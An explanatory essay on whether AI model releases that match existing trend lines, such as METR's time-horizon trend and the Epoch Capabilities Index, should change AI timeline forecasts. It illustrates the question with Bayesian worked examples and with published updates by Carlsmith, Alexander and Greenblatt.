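# Whether AI releases that match existing trend lines should move timeline estimates

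## Trend lines, timeline estimates and the argument that an expected release is no news

People who forecast AI progress often plot the results of past AI systems against their release dates, fit a trend line and extend it to estimate when AI will reach some milestone, such as doing most economically valuable work as well as people do. New systems come out every few weeks, and many land close to an existing trend line. Some forecasters hold that such a release gives no information about the date of the milestone, because anyone who trusted the trend line already expected the release. Others take each such release as a reason to expect the milestone sooner.

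GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, fits both accounts. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well a system finds its way in unfamiliar environments. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, though OpenAI changed two settings of the test software for Astra's run. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains the test, called the result "a meaningful step change". Mink (2026) quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in *OpenAI’s “generational leap” with GPT-6 Astra*: "Welcome to the AGI era" (artificial general intelligence).

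Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had drawn a trend line through the scores of earlier leading models on its own index, using data from 1 September. Extended to the day of Astra's release, the line reaches 165.3. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166. OpenAI's own results table shows little change on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, where Astra got 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 60.9.

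### Timeline estimates

A timeline estimate is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a stated milestone. In conversation, forecasters usually give only a single year, normally the median. This is the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached the milestone.

The choice of milestone alone can move a timeline estimate by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, cite a 2023 survey of AI experts in which the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the question about the same milestone shifts the answers by ten to fifteen years. Prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power had central estimates in the 2030s when the review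 came out.

Even with the milestone fixed, the median leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. Two forecasters can both give a median of 2035 and still disagree widely. One might put a 5% chance on the milestone arriving before 2030 and 5% on it arriving after 2045, while the other puts 30% before 2030 and 30% after 2060. A government deciding what to do in the next three years should care a great deal which of them is right. The second forecaster could also move ten percentage points from "after 2060" to the 2040s, a real change of mind, and the median would still be 2035. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than optimise around a single date.

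### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend line in this debate comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) measured AI systems by the length of the tasks they can finish, defined as the time a skilled person needs.

They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest take a person seconds (picking out which of four files is a shell script, for instance). A middling one, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run much faster takes eight hours. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts; for 21 tasks without human attempts,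 the researchers estimated it. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and for each agent the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit supplies h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The same curve reaches 80% at a shorter task length, h · e^(−1.39/β), which is the agent's 80% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that if an agent can do a task half the time now, its successors will do it 80% of the time about 14 months later.

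Time horizons are easy to misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and agents usually finish several times faster. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent does not have an even chance on every two-hour task. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to the work, as a freelancer would be, and an employee who knows the code may need far less time.

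GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, 3,300 times as long, or nearly twelve doublings. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line through twelve leading models from this period and got a doubling time of 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They added that growth may have sped up since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, by November 2026, the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

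Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H = H₀ · 2^(m/d)

Such a curve is very hard to read on an ordinary chart, because each doubling adds as much height as all the previous growth. With o3 at the top of the page, GPT-2 and everything near it would lie flat on the bottom edge. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + m/d, so a steady doubling time appears as a straight line with slope 1/d. A slowdown bends the line down, and superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter, bends it up.

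Equal steps on such a chart need not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The slope of METR's trend line is also more certain than the height of any point on it. If the tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the slope will barely change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

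In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in late November. The end of 2026 was 402 days after that release, or 1.94 doublings at the old rate of one every 207 days, so extrapolating gives a horizon of about 19 hours (5 × 2^1.94). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes reaching nearly the same figure in January and then raising it to 24 hours because recent progress might have been faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. The same rate can be used to estimate when models will reach a given horizon. Going from o3's 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes six and a half doublings, which would end in December 2028. Kwa and colleagues, allowing for error in the fit, gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

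### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index deals with a different problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and it has a short useful life: early models score near zero, later ones near the maximum, and it tells models apart only in between. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which joins many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that each model has a capability C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

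score = σ(α · (C − D))

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. The paper's dataset has 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if scores from other models link their benchmarks, much as chess ratings can rank players who have never played each other.

The formula helps to explain how Astra could be both a leap and a point on a trend line. A model whose capability is 2/α below a benchmark's difficulty scores 12% on it, a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model 2/α above it scores 88%. When capability rises at a constant rate, the score stays near the floor for a long time, rises quickly, and then levels off near the ceiling, so anyone watching only that benchmark sees a leap.

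Astra's scores also varied by subject. In Lee's breakdown of the index, the model scored a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's abilities, but defend using one because it is simple and the results match other evidence well.

ECI units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no upper limit. Scores can be plotted on a linear axis because they rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Each gain of a fixed number of points therefore corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a roughly fixed factor.

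Epoch's trend line is a straight line fitted to the 13 models that set a new record on release, starting with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The trend line rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. Epoch draws a band around it that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. The band allows for error in the fit and for the usual scatter of models around the line.

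Given that band, a release is "on trend" if it falls within the range that a stated trend line, fitted before the release, predicted for that date. The timing matters because a model used to fit the line affects where the line falls. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic introduced in June 2026 as more capable than any model it had made generally available, sits half a point above Epoch's line, but it is one of the 13 models in the fit. Astra came after the fit, so it could have fallen outside the predicted range.

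The band for 3 September runs from 162.0 to 170.8, so a release would have had to miss the trend line by a good deal to fall outside it. A model at 162.5, barely better than Fable 5, would have been on trend, and so would one at 170, a level the line itself doesn't reach until January 2027.

### The argument, and the intuition against it

With these terms in place, the claim that an on-trend release is no news becomes an argument with four premises:

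1. The release is on trend.
2. The forecaster had already extrapolated that trend, and the timeline estimate reflects it.
3. Evidence that a forecaster expected changes none of the forecaster's beliefs.
4. The date of the milestone depends only on the trend.

The estimate should therefore stay where it was. Similarly, a company's share price should hardly move when it reports exactly the profit that everyone expected, because investors had already "priced in" that profit.

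Suppose someone had decided, before Astra, that the milestone would arrive when the best model reached 200 on the ECI. (The threshold is invented; Epoch offers none.) Epoch's trend line reaches 200 in February 2029. Astra then scores 166, where the line had 165.3. Taking the extra 0.7 points at face value would bring the date forward by less than three weeks, and the band around the line is far too wide to justify even that. On this reasoning, the forecaster may find the ARC-AGI-3 news interesting but should keep the February 2029 estimate. The argument is only about whether the estimated date should move. Someone can accept it and still think that the model is useful or dangerous, that people should act on its arrival, and that the milestone is closer than it was last year because time has passed.

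The opposing intuition is that an expected release is still news, because a trend line summarises the past and cannot guarantee the next point. Exponential growth often flattens into an S-shaped curve, and the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting S-curves to its data, since tiny differences in the early measurements produce very different ceilings. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from the old points alone whether the flattening is about to begin, and a new model that lands on the line is some evidence that it has not. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt counted a year of progress on or slightly above the time-horizon trend as a reason to expect fast progress for longer, and as evidence against a levelling-off soon after GPT-4.

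The length of the extrapolation matters to this side too, because each release on the trend line replaces part of it with a model people can test, and a shorter extrapolation has fewer chances to fail. Going from GPT-2's two seconds to a month-long task takes about eighteen doublings, and a person in 2019 had reason to doubt that any trend would hold for so long. From o3's 110 minutes, six or seven doublings remained. Even a forecaster who adopted Epoch's 90% band as a personal forecast had given a 10% probability to the model landing outside it, and has to reassign that 10% once the model lands inside.

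## What expected evidence can and cannot do to a belief

The third premise of the no-news argument is that expected evidence changes none of a forecaster's beliefs. This is strictly true only if the forecaster was certain of seeing the evidence. If the forecaster was less than certain, the evidence can move an estimate, but probability theory limits how far, and the limits are tight if the forecaster was confident of seeing it.

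### Conservation of expected evidence

Write H for a hypothesis, say that AI reaches the milestone by the end of 2030, and E for a piece of evidence, say that the next release is on trend. Since E either happens or doesn't,

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H|E) · P(E) + P(H|not E) · P(not E)

Here P(H|E) is the probability of H given E, which the forecaster should adopt after seeing E. The right-hand side averages the probabilities the forecaster may hold later, weighting each by how likely it is to come about, and this average must equal today's probability. Yudkowsky (2007) derived the rule this way and named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

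The mathematics is much older. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule's textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. Mathematicians call a sequence of estimates that obeys the rule a martingale. Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, note that building a martingale from such estimates was the first example in Doob's 1953 textbook.

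Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The courts treated an evil life as proof of the accused's guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretend to be virtuous. But if a good life makes guilt more likely, an evil life must make it less likely. A forecaster makes the same mistake by treating a strong new model as a sign that the milestone is near, and a weak one as a sign of the same thing because the laboratories must be hiding something stronger.

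The rule also fixes the relative size of the two possible updates. If the forecaster gave E nine chances in ten, the move on seeing E is one-ninth as large as the opposite move on not seeing it. There is a ceiling as well. P(H|E) · P(E) is only one part of P(H), so

P(H|E) ≤ P(H) / P(E)

If a forecaster gives the milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the on-trend release a 90% chance, seeing the release can raise the 30% estimate to at most 33.3%. It rises that far only if a miss would have lowered it to zero. If a miss would have lowered it to 20%, the release raises it to 31.1%.

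Even that small rise can vanish, because a release can miss a trend line on either side. Suppose the forecaster sees a 5% chance that the model lands above the band, which would raise the estimate to 45%, and a 5% chance that it lands below, which would lower the estimate to 15%. Those two estimates average 30%, the same as the current estimate, so a release inside the band must leave it at 30%. The no-news argument is right in this case, even though the forecaster wasn't certain the release would be on trend. An on-trend release shifts the estimate only when the misses it rules out would, on average, have shifted it the other way.

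### Updates in a predictable direction

Rational forecasters can sometimes predict which way their next update will go, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a May 2023 essay. In his example, someone is 99% sure that Trump won an election and is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. They should be 99% sure that their probability is about to rise. But they shouldn't raise it beforehand, because there is also a 1% chance that it will fall to zero, and the likely gain of one percentage point is balanced by the unlikely loss of 99.

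Carlsmith's main example was GPT-6, still hypothetical when he wrote. Suppose someone is 80% confident that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If it is, they would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Their overall risk estimate today should then be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

They will probably become more worried when the model comes out, since their 80% chance of going up by 8 points is balanced by a 20% chance of going down by 32. But they can't consistently say 10% today if they expect the model to be scary smart and expect to say 50% once they see it.

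A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might later hold, which limits how likely it is to climb. If they now hold a probability p, and there is a chance q that they will later hold at least x times p, then those cases alone contribute at least q · x · p to the average. The average is p, so q can't exceed 1/x. A person at 1% should see at most a 50% chance of ever reaching 2%, and at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10%.

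Carlsmith applies this to a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million, a figure he takes from the philosopher David Thorstad. When GPT-6 arrives, the sceptic starts to feel that the risk might be 1%. If the sceptic had thought GPT-6 was "right on trend" and had given better than even odds to a model at least this impressive, the ceiling above means that the estimate can at most double, to 0.00004%. A jump to 1% would mean that the model was surprising in some other way, or that the original estimate was wrong.

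Carlsmith was writing about the probability of catastrophe, which depends on much besides how capable AI is. Dates depend more directly on capability, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose someone gives METR's trend line an 80% chance of holding until 2030, and gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving by then. The milestone can then have at most a 12.5% chance if the trend holds. To test this, they can imagine a 2030 in which the line has held and models finish tasks that take a person a month. If they would then give the milestone a 50% chance, their estimates are inconsistent, and they should change one of them now.

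### Gut reactions to expected models

Carlsmith argues that people's numbers fail to fit together like this because they hold a belief explicitly while their gut feeling doesn't reflect it. He compares them to young men who leave for a war knowing that trenches are unpleasant, but only grasp what that means once they arrive. He had expected language models to improve fast and had no theory predicting that the trend would change, yet part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones.

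In April 2023 Carlsmith opened a paper about 25 AI agents that lived in a simulated town and organised a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to believe that he lives in a simulation too. But a friend had told him months earlier that such agents were coming, and he hadn't doubted it. He considers this shift in his belief a plain mistake, because the paper contained nothing he had not already believed.

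His published numbers had a similar fault. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of about 8% if the systems exist. But when he imagined facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would justify. He soon raised the 5% to more than 10%.

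When an on-trend model shocks a forecaster, the shock is often evidence about the old estimate. The forecaster may have drawn the trend line without asking what the world would look like at the far end of it. Such a person should update, even though the release was on trend, because the old estimate never accounted for it. Carlsmith is firm that nobody should keep a bad number just to look consistent. He also warns against relying too heavily on the arithmetic, and imagines a pedant who demands the probability that the next president will be a potato, then objects when the answer changes from one in 10^50 to one in 10^40.

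The shocked later self may not deserve trust. The formula uses the probabilities a forecaster now thinks would be right given each possible piece of evidence, and people do not always arrive at those probabilities when the evidence comes. Philosophers call the rule of deferring to one's own later opinion the Reflection Principle. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, reaches a version of it by treating the future self as an advisor whose judgment one trusts completely, and amends it for cases in which that self has lost information. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person with a phobia of flying who knows that boarding the plane will raise their estimate of the chance of a crash, but who should not raise it in advance.

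Excitement in the week of a launch may work like the phobia. Carlsmith mostly sides with his later self about AI, because he will have seen more by then, but he calls this a judgment call. A forecaster who has been through several launches is better placed to make that call because they have seen whether earlier jumps lasted more than a few weeks.

### Waterfalls, car trips and deadlines

Some estimates should rise when events go as expected. In an example Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of dying is now 8%. After a mile they will probably see no sign, which would mean there is a waterfall and raise their risk to 10%. They can therefore be 80% confident that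 they will become more worried about dying, even though they probably won't die.

The other example is a long drive planned for three o'clock, with a 10% chance of being cancelled. The risk of an accident that day gradually rises as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, then falls during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 20% chance that AI progress will stall in the coming year. They think the milestone has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 without a stall and no chance with one, so their estimate today is 32%. If releases stay on trend all year and the stall does not come, the estimate should rise to 40%, even though the forecaster already thought such a year was by far the most likely. If they end the year at 60%, the absence of a stall explains only the rise to 40%, and the other 20 points need some other explanation.

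The probability that the milestone arrives by a fixed date should fall as time passes without it. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 30% chance of arriving within five years, spread evenly at six percentage points a year. If the first year passes without it, 24 of the remaining 94 points fall within the last four years, so the probability of arrival by the original date drops to 25.5%. A forecaster who still says 30% for that date has shortened their timeline, perhaps without noticing. The effect is much weaker for forecasters who saw little chance of arrival in the first year.

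### Learning from single events

In January 2024 the essayist Scott Alexander argued more broadly against learning much from dramatic events. His leading example was whether COVID escaped from a laboratory. Suppose that before the pandemic someone was evenly split between two theories, one putting the chance of a pandemic from a lab leak at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Their forecast for the next decade would be the average, about 21%.

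If the decade brings such a pandemic, the odds between the theories move from 50:50 to 76:24 and the forecast rises to 27.5%. If it doesn't, the odds move to 42:58 and the forecast falls to 20%. The less likely outcome moves the forecast several times as far, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Alexander argues that neither outcome moves it much. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at a forecast of 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so the origin of COVID hardly matters to that decision.

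Alexander treats terrorism the same way. Before the attacks of September 2001, an analyst could have estimated from the sizes of past attacks that an enormous one would come about every fifty years. The analyst would then have set a budget based on that estimate and kept to it when the attack came. The United States has had more than a hundred mass shootings, and Alexander thinks the latest one should not change anyone's politics.

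Alexander allows several exceptions:

- An event can remind people to add years of neglected data to an old model, or reveal that the model is broken.
- An event that someone thought nearly impossible should change their mind even if it happens only once.
- Some events show how a thing works, and frequencies don't come into it. A person whose spouse cheats at the first opportunity has learned a lot from one case.

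He also thinks that dramatic events help people to act together, which is separate from what they should believe.

AI releases fit this account only in part. Alexander's list of shootings is long, so one more does little to help predict the next. The trend line on Epoch AI's index rests on 13 models from about two years, and a break in it would probably last, because if progress flattens, later models will fall short too. One release can therefore be better evidence about the future than the latest shooting on Alexander's list, and a release that clearly misses the trend would come close to his third exception. A release that matches the trend still warrants a smaller update than a clear miss.

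Alexander's advice depends on having a distribution before the event, and few people write theirs down. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, posted in October 2023 before Google released its Gemini model, is an exception. The writer expected Gemini to be about as good as GPT-4, and would be surprised by a difference of more than 10 percentage points, averaged over many benchmarks. If Gemini turned out substantially better, the writer would become slightly more confident in short timelines, and if it was substantially worse, would move slightly towards longer ones.

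Writing down in advance how to interpret a release could make it harder to respond properly if the release matters for reasons nobody foresaw. But the written record lets people check later whether they expected the release, which is hard to do reliably from memory.

### Why the median can move predictably

Conservation of expected evidence applies to probabilities, but forecasters mostly publish medians. Foster and Stine show that the probability of an unknown quantity falling below any fixed threshold is a martingale. For example, today's probability that the milestone arrives by the end of 2035 must equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later. The median arrival date need not equal the average of the medians the forecaster expects to hold later.

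Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will either reach a given milestone fairly soon or run into a long delay. They give a 48% chance that it reaches the milestone by the end of 2035 and a 50% chance by the end of 2045, so their median is 2045. They think there is an 80% chance that the next major release will be on trend.

| | Chance | Arrival by end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 48% | 2045 |
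| After an on-trend release | 80% | 51% | 2035 |
| After a disappointing release | 20% | 36% | 2050 |

The forecaster's later probability will on average equal today's, since 0.8 × 51% + 0.2 × 36% = 48%. Their later median will on average be 2038, seven years earlier than today's, and this is not irrational. A release they fully expected moves the median by ten years but the probability by only three points. Anyone who saw only the medians before and after the release would think that the forecaster had either learned something very important or failed to account for something obvious.

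Conservation of expected evidence applies to a forecaster's average date, but not to their median. The average is of little use here, though, because many forecasters give some probability to the milestone never arriving, which leaves no average date to compute. Checking whether someone had already accounted for a release requires their probability for a fixed year, before and after the release.

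Foster and Stine also work out how much total movement to expect from a forecast. They measure it by summing the squared changes in probability until the question resolves, including the final jump to 0 or 100%. For a forecast that starts at p, the expected total is p(1 − p). A forecast that starts at 30% has an expected total of 0.21, and each ten-point change adds 0.01 to the running total. A forecaster who moved ten points at every major release, with one release every three weeks, would reach 0.21 in about fifteen months. One such record could be bad luck, but Foster and Stine treat totals that regularly exceed the expected figure as a sign that forecasts move more than they should.

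### Years of revisions in one direction

Some forecasters revise their estimates in the same direction year after year, which looks like a repeated failure to account for developments they should have expected. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Basil Halperin objected that this pattern need not be irrational. Rational learning can be very slow when the underlying process drifts slowly, and slow learning produces revisions that look predictable. Halperin's evidence came from economics.

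Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied professional forecasts of American interest rates from 1981 to 2019. Rates fell for most of that time, and forecasts made a year ahead were persistently too high, by about 0.7 percentage points on average. Farmer and colleagues argue that such errors don't prove that forecasters waste information, as economists have often concluded, because the standard tests assume that forecasters know the true model that generates the data, and no forecaster does.

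One model of interest rates uses artificial forecasters who update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, but have to learn how rates behave. Rates are the sum of a part that returns to normal and a part that drifts without returning. The two look alike from one quarter to the next, so it takes decades to tell how much of each there is. The artificial forecasters start in 1951 with the reasonable belief that rates mostly return to normal, as they had under the gold standard. After nearly 70 years of data, they are still some way from the truth, and they make much the same errors as real forecasters.

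The pattern in forecasters' errors depends on their starting beliefs. Farmer and colleagues simulated 500 histories for each of three starting beliefs. Errors tended to repeat when forecasters initially underestimated how long changes in rates last, and to reverse when they initially overestimated it. The pattern disappeared when their initial beliefs were centred on the truth.

This defense of past revisions also applies to AI. Someone who has shortened their timeline every year since 2022 may have started with a sensible estimate of progress that happened to be too slow, and a few years of noisy releases would correct it only gradually. Their record alone doesn't show that they reasoned badly. But the artificial forecasters could not have used their past errors to do better, and at every date they expected their future forecasts to be free of the pattern, which was visible only in hindsight.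 The defense doesn't cover a forecaster who expects today that their probability of arrival by 2030 will be higher, on average, after next year's releases. That forecaster should raise it now.

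## How one on-trend release can move forecasters in different directions

Two forecasters who trust the same trend line can both be right to move their estimates in opposite directions when a new model lands on it. The model would probably have landed below the line if progress were slowing down and above it if progress were speeding up, so an on-trend release is evidence against both. A forecaster who had mostly expected a slowdown will then expect the milestone sooner, and one who had been counting on an acceleration will expect it later.

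### Three forecasters and one release

Suppose AI progress over the next few years will either slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate. The next release has a 20% chance of being on trend under a slowdown, 70% under steady growth and 25% under acceleration. Individual models scatter around any trend line, so a release can miss the trend under steady growth or match it after progress has begun to slow or speed up. The chance that the milestone arrives by some near date is 5% under a slowdown, 30% under steady growth and 80% under acceleration. All these numbers are illustrative.

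A sceptic gives the slowdown a probability of 0.6, steady growth 0.3 and acceleration 0.1. Before the release, the sceptic's estimate for the near date is

0.6 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.1 × 80% = 20%

The release turns out to be on trend. Bayes' rule tells the sceptic to multiply each prior by the chance of an on-trend release in that case:

- Slowdown: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- Steady growth: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
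- Acceleration: 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025

These add up to 0.355, which is the probability the sceptic had given to an on-trend release. Dividing each product by 0.355 gives the new probabilities: 34% for a slowdown, 59% for steady growth and 7% for acceleration. The estimate for the near date becomes

0.34 × 5% + 0.59 × 30% + 0.07 × 80% = 25%

A mixed forecaster starts with probabilities of 0.3 for a slowdown, 0.5 for steady growth and 0.2 for acceleration. A bullish forecaster starts with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The same steps give the results below. The last row uses a later date, by which the milestone has a 20% chance of arriving under a slowdown, 85% under steady growth and 98% under acceleration.

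| | Sceptic | Mixed forecaster | Bullish forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 60% → 34% | 30% → 13% | 10% → 4% |
| Steady growth | 30% → 59% | 50% → 76% | 50% → 74% |
| Acceleration | 10% → 7% | 20% → 11% | 40% → 21% |
| Milestone by the near date | 20% → 25% | 32.5% → 32.2% | 47.5% → 39.6% |
| Milestone by the later date | 47% → 64% | 68% → 78% | 84% → 85% |

All three forecasters became more confident in steady growth, but their timelines changed in different ways. The sceptic now expects the milestone sooner, the bullish forecaster expects it later, and the mixed forecaster's near-date estimate has hardly changed.

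The near-date estimates differ because an acceleration changes the chance of the milestone arriving that early more than a slowdown does. Moving one percentage point of probability from slowdown to steady growth raises the estimate by a quarter of a point, since the chance of arrival rises from 5% to 30%. Moving one point from acceleration to steady growth lowers the estimate by half a point, since the chance falls from 80% to 30%. The mixed forecaster moves 17 points out of slowdown, which adds 4.2 points, and 9 points out of acceleration, which removes 4.6. The bullish forecaster's estimate gains only 1.4 points from the first shift and loses 9.4 from the second.

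For the later date, the weights are reversed. Steady growth gets there by then 85% of the time, so the mixed forecaster loses only about 1 point when probability shifts from acceleration to steady growth, but gains 11 when it shifts from slowdown to steady growth. The release therefore raises their estimate for the later date by ten points, though anyone who asked only about the near date would conclude that it had taught them nothing.

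A second on-trend release would bring the three near-date estimates to 28%, 31% and 34%, if the chance of such a release depends only on which of the three cases is true. The estimates are approaching 30%, which is what someone certain of steady growth would give. The no-news argument applies exactly to that person, whose estimate is the same before and after the release. Other forecasters can work out what probability they would give for a date if they were sure the trend would hold, and expect a run of on-trend releases to move their estimate towards that probability.

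### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's longer timelines

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The model disappointed much of the public, but METR measured its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, close to what Ryan Greenblatt had predicted in the weeks before the release.

Greenblatt's median prediction for GPT-5's time horizon was 2.75 hours. He started from o3's horizon, which METR then put at about an hour and a half. The faster trend of 2024 and 2025 had a doubling time of four months, and GPT-5 was due about four months after o3, so simple extrapolation gave three hours. He lowered this slightly because of early reports about GPT-5 and because Claude Opus 4 had done worse than he expected. He also wrote that a horizon above six hours, two doublings beyond o3, would mean that progress in 2025 had been relatively fast, and that he would expect this to continue. A result below trend would mean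 the case for unusually fast progress in 2025 and 2026 was weak.

In the August post for Redwood Research, written after the release, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. He therefore shifted ten percentage points out of the period before 2029, half to the next four years and half to later years.

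Progress had at least kept pace with the historical trend. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, says autonomous AI abilities may have recently advanced "even faster than the long-term trend". Greenblatt also put the doubling time at around 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run, though he thought a single jump at o3 might explain the difference.

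His estimate moved later because he had begun the year giving real weight to much faster progress. He had thought companies might greatly expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, and that bigger training runs might start to work well. Models might then have reached an eight-hour horizon by August. Companies did scale up both, but no very large jump followed. For him, as for the bullish forecaster in the table, a result on the trend line ruled out more of the chance of faster progress than of slower progress.

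Greenblatt's case for a low probability by 2029 has several steps:

- AI would first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. Reaching that by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days on average, about twice the long-run speed, and he gave it a 25% chance.
- Going from there to automating all research engineering would probably take substantially more than a year, even with AI speeding up the work. His median was around two years.
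- Going from research engineering to the whole of AI research and development might take another three months to a year and a half.

He expected a doubling about every 170 days instead. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, so reaching a working month of 167 hours would take between eight and nine doublings, or about four years. He concluded that most paths to full automation before 2028 now required a breakthrough that departed from the trend.

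Another year of rapid growth also makes the METR trend line more trustworthy, and Greenblatt thought this was a reasonable case for raising the 2033 estimate, as the bullish forecaster does for the later date in the table. But he judged that the missing fast progress outweighed it. The steps above help explain why. Four years to month-long tasks, two more to automated research engineering and up to a year and a half after that lead to a date around 2032. Adding up medians like this also gives too early a date, because each step has some chance of taking very long. He therefore could not count on steady growth to get there by the start of 2033, and losing the fast scenarios still lowered his estimate for that date.

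Cutting the probability of full automation by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15% roughly halves the odds, from 1:3 to about 1:6. Bayes' rule supports that cut if the evidence of 2025 was about half as likely in a world where full automation comes by then as in a world where it doesn't. Progress in 2025 was faster than usual but included no big jump, so that is a fairly modest claim, at least for someone who thought early automation would probably require such a jump.

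### Disagreement with Kokotajlo, and the charge of overreaction

Daniel Kokotajlo, who was lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and has since revised his own dates, disagreed with Greenblatt mainly on two points. The first was whether growth would become strongly superexponential before AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. They defined this as an average doubling time of half the 170 days Greenblatt expected. Kokotajlo put the probability at about 35%, and Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15%. The second was the gap between doing month-long benchmark tasks and fully automating research engineering, which Greenblatt thought was probably large.

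Greenblatt expected superexponential growth to matter eventually. He thought that someone who can manage a project of several months already has the skills for one that lasts years, while someone who can finish a day's work may lack the skills for a long project. Each doubling in length should therefore get easier past a certain point. He put that point at a few months for people and later for AI, and noted that the METR data so far fitted an ordinary exponential well.

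GPT-5 could do little to settle either disagreement. Early in superexponential growth, the doubling time has barely begun to shrink, so the first few data points lie close to an ordinary exponential. The disagreement about the gap after month-long tasks concerns work that no model could do in 2025. Two people can therefore agree about what an on-trend release shows and still have timelines that differ by years.

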